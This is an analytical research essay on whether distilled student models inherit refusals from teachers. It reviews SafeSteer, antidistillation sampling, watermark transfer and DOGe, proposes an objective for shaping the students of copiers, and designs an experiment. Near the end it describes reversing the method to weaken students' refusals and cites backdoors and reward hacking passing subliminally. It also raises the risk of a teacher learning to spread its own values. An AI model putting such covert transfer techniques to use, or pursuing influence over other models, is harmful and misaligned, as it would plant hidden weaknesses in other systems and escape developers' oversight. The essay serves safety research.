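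The refusal sentence seems to make the student refuse harmless prompts because it is repetitive. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama's compliance with harmless prompts fell from 71% to 44%, almost as low as with a refusal. Using fifteen different refusal sentences reduced compliance less than using a single fixed one. A student trained on the same opening after every alarming word can learn to react to the word alone, and then treat a request about blowing up a balloon like one about blowing up a house.

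These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose students did better on short refusals than on long, thoughtful replies, but the long replies in the two studies differ. Kim and Kim's reasons only explain why the request is dangerous, while many of o1-mini's boundary replies discuss the subject itself. A student can learn from Kim and Kim's reasons that some requests lead to harm, whereas o1-mini's replies can teach it to discuss such requests. Kim and Kim used only raw models, so it is still unknown whether reasons also help a student that already refuses.

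### SafeSteer, for a trainer with full access

Training a student to refuse is much easier when the trainer has access to the teacher's internals. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) made chat models refuse more reliably with only 100 harmful prompts and no ordinary data. The teacher was the student's own starting model, with the refusal direction added to its activations at every position so that it refused almost everything.

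They then compared the altered and unaltered models' probabilities to find the 50 tokens that the alteration favoured most consistently. Some begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and others belong to the explanation, such as "illegal" and "harmful". During training, the student wrote its own replies to the harmful prompts, and the teacher scored them on those 50 tokens alone:

loss at each position = Σ p_s(v) log (p_s(v) / p_t(v))

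The sum is over the 50 tokens v, and p_s and p_t are the student's and teacher's probabilities for each token. This is the usual on-policy score, computed only over the tokens that matter for refusing.

Across seven safety tests, the average rate of successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and its general ability did not change. The two Llama models improved less, by about 1 point and 0.2 points. The teacher had refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, including the question "Who is Larry Page?", but the students did not over-refuse.

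Surprisingly, over-refusal didn't pass to the students, even though no harmless prompt in the training trained them to keep answering. This is probably because the starting models could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the small, targeted change didn't affect that ability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model that can already refuse. The method can also make a model much less safe. When they chose the 50 tokens from text by the unaltered model, the selection filled with line breaks, and the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B in one test rose from 1% to 75%.

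Someone copying Claude or GPT-6 from outside can't alter the teacher's activations and normally can't see its probabilities. Zhang and colleagues trained on text because o1-mini's probabilities weren't available. In tests by Mansurov and colleagues, triggered refusals passed to students because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities, though the prompts mattered too. With a trigger made of common words, students refused 57.5% of triggered prompts after learning from the teacher's probabilities on general questions, but only 5% after learning from its probabilities on number sequences.

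Training on probabilities doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which it damaged safety more than training on text did. SafeSteer combines probabilities with harmful prompts, the student's own replies and a narrow penalty, and any of these could explain its different result.

An outside copier has full access to its own student, however, and could use SafeSteer on it without Claude's help. It could also use ordinary safety training. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that distillation from R1 made models less safe, and that targeted training afterwards made them safer than their starting models, with no notable loss of reasoning. A copier that wants a model that refuses can therefore get one with little effort, whatever the teacher's answers contain.

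### When refusals in the data help, do nothing or harm

Refusals in the data are most likely to help when the student starts as a raw model and the refusals are direct, give reasons and make up at least about 1% of the examples. The open chat models of 2023 came close to meeting these conditions. Bianchi and colleagues note that one of them, Vicuna, refuses to explain how to kill someone. A student that already refuses can also benefit, as Llama and Qwen did from o1-mini's simple refusals, but they trained only on those refusals.

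In a commercial campaign, a few hundred refusals would probably have no effect, because almost every training step would use other data. A student that starts as a chat model would also decline most of the same requests already, so each refusal would add little to its loss and barely change it. Meanwhile, the ordinary answers may be making it refuse less, as Budathoki and colleagues found with far fewer examples. Nobody has tested training a chat model on millions of ordinary answers and a few hundred refusals.

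The refusals could do harm if many are borderline, as many might be in relayed traffic. Zhang and colleagues used prompts that researchers had collected to test safety, and a third of o1-mini's replies were still borderline. Real users more often ask about a medicine, a weapon in a novel or a weakness in their own network, and a good model answers such questions only in part. A partial answer is probably right for the user, but a student trained on it may learn to discuss the subject without learning to stop where the teacher did.

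## How a developer could train a model for its effect on copies

In the experiments so far, whatever students learned about refusing was a side effect. Tang and Yen trained a teacher to avoid harm and then looked at how much of this its students learned. They didn't use what the students learned to decide how to train the teacher, but a developer who wanted safer copies could.

The crude way is trial and error. The developer trains ten versions of the teacher, distils each into a student, tests the students on harmful requests, and releases the teacher whose student did best. But every version needs its own distillation, which takes too much compute to repeat for each of the thousands of small adjustments in a training run. Another method needs less compute because it estimates the effect of a single answer.

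### The objective

The developer wants a teacher that stays useful and whose ordinary answers produce a less harmful student:

choose φ to maximise U(φ) − λ H(θ(φ))

Here φ is the teacher's parameters, which the developer controls, and U(φ) is the teacher's usefulness, such as the share of coding tasks it completes. θ(φ) is the student a copier gets by training a starting model, θ₀, on this teacher's ordinary answers. H is the student's harm loss, which is high when the student behaves badly on a private set of test prompts. λ sets how much weight the developer gives harm loss relative to usefulness. If λ is 0.5, the developer will give up one unit of usefulness to cut the harm loss by more than two units.

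The developer could calculate H much as the copier calculates its own loss. The developer would pair each harmful test request with a refusal, and each harmless request that merely sounds dangerous with a helpful answer. H is the average of −log p over these target replies. The harmless requests are included to penalise over-refusal.

This is a two-level problem, because the developer's choice of teacher depends on the outcome of the copier's training. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) sets up a problem of the same form for the opposite purpose, which is to train a teacher that stays good at its tasks while any student distilled from it is bad at them. It defines the student as the one with the lowest distillation loss. That definition doesn't work for refusals, because the two toy models in the missing-data argument had the same loss and only one of them refused. So θ(φ) has to depend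 on the starting model and the copier's training recipe, and the developer knows neither for certain.

### What one answer does to the student

Suppose the student trains on one answer, y, to a prompt, x. Let g_answer be the gradient of −log p(y | x; θ), a list of numbers showing how fast the loss on this answer rises as each parameter rises. One training step moves the student's parameters from θ to θ − η g_answer, where η is the learning rate. Let g_harm be the gradient of the harm loss. For a small step, the harm loss changes by g_harm multiplied by the movement:

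H(θ − η g_answer) − H(θ) ≈ −η (g_harm · g_answer)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step that teaches the student this answer also makes the student less harmful.

In an invented example, a student has two parameters, a harm loss of 2.00 and a harm gradient of (1, 4). The learning rate is 0.01. A user asks for a script that deletes old records, and the teacher could write either of two that work equally well.

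| Answer | Gradient of its loss | Dot product with (1, 4) | Harm loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1.93 |
| B | (3, −1) | 3 − 4 = −1 | 2.01 |

The student learns both scripts equally fast, since one step cuts the loss on each by about 0.10. The teacher should therefore write A. A may be visibly more careful, for example because it backs up the records first, or the two scripts might differ only in the wording of a comment.

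In these terms, the missing-data argument is that the dot product for coding answers is close to zero, or negative as often as positive. Even if that is true on average, the developer could still gain as long as some good answers to a prompt score higher than others.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) worked out how a teacher should use such scores. They wanted to make students worse, but their result holds for any score. With the sign changed for safety, the best teacher within a fixed distance of the original multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(κs), where s is the answer's dot product and κ sets the strength, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the original teacher was equally likely to write A or B, the new one writes A 69% of the time with a κ of 0.1 and 98% of the time with a κ of 0.5. A higher κ also moves the teacher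 further from its natural answers, so its usefulness will eventually suffer.

The developer could build the preference into the teacher by sampling several answers to each prompt, discarding those that fail the user's task, and using DPO to train the teacher to prefer the highest-scoring answers that remain.

Like the theorem about subliminal learning, the approximation covers only one small step. Both gradients change as the student learns, so the original scores may be of little use after a million answers. There is some reason for hope, because a slight effect built up over many steps in Kitkana and Arora's digit-recognition network, but that network was tiny and started from the same parameters as its teacher.

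### Antidistillation sampling

The nearest existing method has the opposite aim. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that is meant to produce reasoning traces that read well enough for users but make poor training data. The method changes how the software picks each next token, without changing the teacher's parameters. It favours tokens that would raise a student's loss on some task, such as mathematics, if the student trained on them.

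Calculating a separate gradient for every token the teacher might write next would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut that relies on the dot product being the same in either order. Instead of asking how training on a token would change the student's loss on the task, they ask how a small change in the student along the gradient of that loss would alter the token's probability. They note in a footnote that the procedure adapts easily to *lowering* a loss, although they didn't test this. For safety, it would work as follows:

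1. The developer chooses a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student, and calculates g_harm for it once.
2. The developer makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its parameters a small distance, ε, against g_harm. This copy is slightly safer than the original.
3. At each position in an answer, both copies compute the probability of every possible next token. A token's score is (log p_safer − log p_proxy) / ε.
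4. The software adds κ times this score to the teacher's own log-probability for the token, and then picks the next token as usual.

The teacher therefore tends to choose words that a slightly safer model would be more likely to use. These words would resemble the divergence tokens in Tang and Yen's science answers.

Savani and colleagues tested their version with a Qwen proxy, a Llama student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The teacher could still solve about 70% of mathematics problems, but training on its answers made the student worse. The effect therefore carried over to a student from a different model family than the proxy, as it would also need to in a safety version. Making the teacher's word choice more random did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to about 20%.

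The text becomes considerably worse. In one printed example at the 70% setting, the teacher answers a question about a painter's sales by writing "fiber" several times, apologising that its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, and then solving the problem correctly. At a milder setting, where the teacher gets 82% right, its reasoning is normal until the conclusion, where it calls the girl in the problem "Stingy Betty". A safety version could go wrong in the same way, because strange text might lower the proxy's harm loss as much as careful text does. A developer would have to keep κ low and check that people still like the answers.

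Later tests have found weaknesses in the original method, antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the answers that helped it most. On school mathematics, students of an undefended teacher scored 57%. Antidistillation sampling cut this to 34% for a student that weighted all answers equally, but only to 52% for one that chose its own weights. It also made the teacher take almost three times as long to write. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that modest changes in what the copier can do turn an apparently strong defence into a weak one. Javaheri and colleagues found the same when the copier uses reinforcement learning after distillation.

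These failures don't directly apply to a safety version, because they depend on the copier wanting the skill that the defence withholds. Scripts A and B teach coding equally well, so a copier who weights answers by how well they teach coding has no reason to prefer B. But a copier who deletes strange-looking text will also remove any part of the safety effect that depends on that text.

Sampling also works only while the developer runs the model. In DOGe, Li and colleagues build the defence into the teacher's parameters by training only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. One part of their loss keeps the teacher accurate, and another pushes its reasoning, but not its final answers, away from what several proxy students would predict. This kind of change remains when a developer publishes the model's parameters, so a version designed for safety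 could affect copies made from an open model.

### Signals that survive in students

Watermarks provide better evidence that a deliberate signal in ordinary text can survive distillation. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green" list of possible next tokens, and the software makes the teacher slightly more likely to generate tokens from that list. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

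Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions and answers, then trained an original Llama model on them. Even when only 5% of this text was watermarked, the student detectably favoured green tokens, and a result that strong would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The researchers had access to the student's parameters but didn't need to know which answers it had trained on. The student did about as well on standard tests as one trained on unmarked text.

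The watermark also partly survived further training. In a student trained on 10% marked text, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written conversations raised the probability of getting the detected signal by chance from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸, which is weaker but still overwhelming evidence of the watermark.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) then combined the two ideas in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*. They adapted antidistillation sampling to make the student favour green tokens. At the same teacher accuracy on school mathematics, the probability of seeing so strong a signal by chance fell from 0.09 with an ordinary watermark to 0.01. The method also worked when the proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* is the best evidence that the techniques behind antidistillation sampling can do something other than make students worse. *Protecting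 Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting the reasoning can also add a mark that a few queries can detect, with almost no false alarms.

A watermark is much easier to pass on than a refusal, though. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 tokens to detect the 5% mark, so a tiny bias in each was enough. A refusal has to be more likely than compliance at the start of a single reply. The student also learns the watermark directly from the text, and only has to repeat it in similar text. When they trained a student on marked English and tested it in other languages, the evidence weakened from a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ to one of about 10⁻² in the weakest case. A refusal learned from coding answers would have to carry over to weapons requests, which is a bigger change than a change of language.

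### Guessing the copier's model and recipe

The main weakness of this approach is that g_harm and g_answer are specific to each student. A developer calculates them on a proxy student and hopes that they point in similar directions in the copier's model. DOGe formally assumes that its proxy students are representative of the students people will actually train, and its guarantee depends on that assumption.

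The evidence for this hope is mixed. Antidistillation sampling and the fingerprints carried over from Qwen to Llama. But subliminal learning usually works only when teacher and student share a base model, and Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding Mistral teacher had no effect on Granite. A developer could average the harm loss over several proxies, which would favour answers that help most of them, but this would probably weaken the effect on any one student.

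Guessing a copy's starting model may be fairly easy, because DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, publish the parameters of many of their models. An American developer could use last year's Qwen as a proxy for the starting model of next year's. However, the proxies in these experiments had about 3 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that gradients from a model of that size are any guide to those of a model a hundred times larger.

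The copier's training recipe is harder to guess, because the same choice can help one kind of signal and hurt another. Sander and colleagues' watermark was much easier to detect after full training than after a variant of LoRA, with p-values of about 10⁻³² and 10⁻¹¹. Blank and colleagues found that a student model picked up its teacher's love of cats only when it was trained with LoRA. A developer who tuned the teacher's answers for one training method could therefore have little or no effect on a copy trained with the other. The copier may also paraphrase the answers, mix in another teacher's, or apply reinforcement learning, and the developer can't test every combination.

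### The experiment that is missing

No one seems to have published an experiment in which they trained a teacher for its effect on students and then tested whether the students refused more harmful requests. Tang and Yen's experiment comes closest, but their students' refusals showed no consistent pattern. Konig and colleagues could have run a simple version of the experiment by distilling a teacher steered towards refusing.

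*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment passed from teacher to student through three methods of distillation, including on-policy training in which the student never saw the teacher's text. How much passed depended on the training data. An aligned teacher also restored alignment, which hints that a developer could train a model to pass on good behaviour. But restoring good behaviour is probably easier than adding refusals to a chat model that already has some.

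A decisive experiment would vary three things:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Original; trained for its effect on students; trained the same way towards a meaningless goal |
| Student's starting model | Same family as the teacher; a family that no proxy came from |
| Refusals in the extraction data | None; a few hundred |

That makes twelve combinations. The teacher with the meaningless goal is a control, since any disturbance of a teacher may change its students. Its goal could simply be a random direction in place of g_harm. All three teachers should refuse about equally often and solve the same problems, and the researchers should keep only prompts that all three answered correctly.

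The researchers would then test each student for refusal, over-refusal and harm avoidance. The harmful requests in the tests must be of different kinds from those used to calculate g_harm, or the experiment will measure only how well the developer targeted the test. The starting models should not already refuse nearly everything, because they need room to improve. The researchers would then train every student further with rewards for working code and repeat the tests.

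Chance is a serious problem at this scale. Suppose changing the random seed typically moves a student's score by 4 points. With five seeds per combination, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 4 × √(2/5), or about 2.5 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of 5 points or more. The experiment would take 60 distillations before any further training. With small students, a university could afford this and a large developer could do it easily. Each student should learn from at least tens of thousands of answers, since Dong and colleagues found that some traits become clear only at that size.

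The possible results would mean quite different things.

| Result for students of the specially trained teacher | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| More refusals in both families with none in the data, and no more over-refusal | Ordinary answers can pass refusals to an outside copier |
| More refusals in the teacher's own family only | The method helps a company copying its own model, but few outside copiers |
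| More refusals only when the data contain some | The training makes refusals easier to learn, but a copier who collects only code gets none |
| More harm avoidance but no more refusals | The copy protects bystanders and may still answer the weapons request |
| Refusals and over-refusal rise together | The copy has learned general reluctance |
| A gain that vanishes after training on code | Only copies that skip this training keep the protection |

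Libon and colleagues argue that any claim about a distillation defence should state how many requests the copier can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it do. Claims about training a model for its effect on copies should state the same things. A result from a copier that asks each question once and trains on every answer wouldn't show what happens when a copier asks each question four times and trains only on the best answer.

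### Whether a developer should do it

Some people distil a model with permission. Savani and colleagues point out that OpenAI sells distillation as a service. Suppose a hospital pays for this to build a small model that answers questions about poisoning. The hospital needs frank answers about overdoses. If the teacher's text has made the student more likely to refuse, the hospital has paid for a faulty model and can't find the fault by reading its data.

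A developer could reply by using the method only where it suspects unauthorised copying. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes such a defence, which gives ordinary users normal answers and changes the teacher's writing style when it detects a malicious query. Xu and colleagues expect developers to use their fingerprints in the same way. Wrongly suspecting a user would also do less harm than with a defence that spoils answers, because the user would get script A where they might have got script B. But a developer who is sure that somebody is copying will probably block them. And if permitted customers never get the altered answers, those who would have welcomed a more careful copy miss out, so it seems better to offer permitted customers the choice.

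A more basic objection is that the influence would be hidden. The copier hasn't agreed to let a competitor shape its model's behaviour, and neither have the copy's users, who broke no contract. The influence would also reach developers who never meant to copy anyone, because people post models' answers online and other developers train on them.

The usual reply is that teachers influence their students anyway, as Tang and Yen's two ordinary teachers apparently did, so a developer that ignores the effect still influences copies without knowing how. This is a persuasive argument for measuring the effect, but a less persuasive one for steering it in secret. A method that passes on refusals to help with weapons could also pass on a reluctance to criticise the developer, or the silence on political topics that DeepSeek apparently wanted from its own models.

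The developer could answer part of the objection by disclosing that it trains its models this way, which behaviours it aims at, and what tests it ran on students. Unlike a fingerprint, a safety effect doesn't need a secret key. Disclosure would show copiers what to remove, but this adds little risk because those who want to remove refusals can already do so easily. It would also let permitted customers and outside researchers check the developer's claims.

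Disclosure can also create false confidence. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence that passes a weak test can be worse than none, because companies and regulators stop looking for a better one. The same could happen if a developer advertised "inherited safeguards" after testing two small student models.

Rewarding the teacher for its effect on later models might also teach it to pursue that effect, and safety researchers would normally want to prevent a model from trying to spread its own values. Scoring the teacher's answers with a separate proxy, and never telling it what the scores are for, should reduce this risk, but nobody has tested whether it does.

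The most serious objection is that the method works equally well in reverse. If a developer changes the sign of H, the same calculation finds the harmless-looking answers that do most to weaken a student's refusals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that a backdoor and a tendency to hack can pass to students through subliminal learning, although the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. Somebody could offer a good, cheap model in the hope that others would train their own models on its answers and pass on a weakness to them.

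Defenders of the research can argue that measuring whether refusals pass to a student gives an attacker little new, because Savani and colleagues published the underlying method in 2025 and researchers have already demonstrated far more harmful transfer than protective transfer. This argument is weaker for work that makes the effect reliable across unknown starting models and able to survive reinforcement learning, because attackers can't yet do those things either. A cautious developer could publish the tests and results first, and withhold methods for making the effect more durable until there is a dependable way to detect it in a student.
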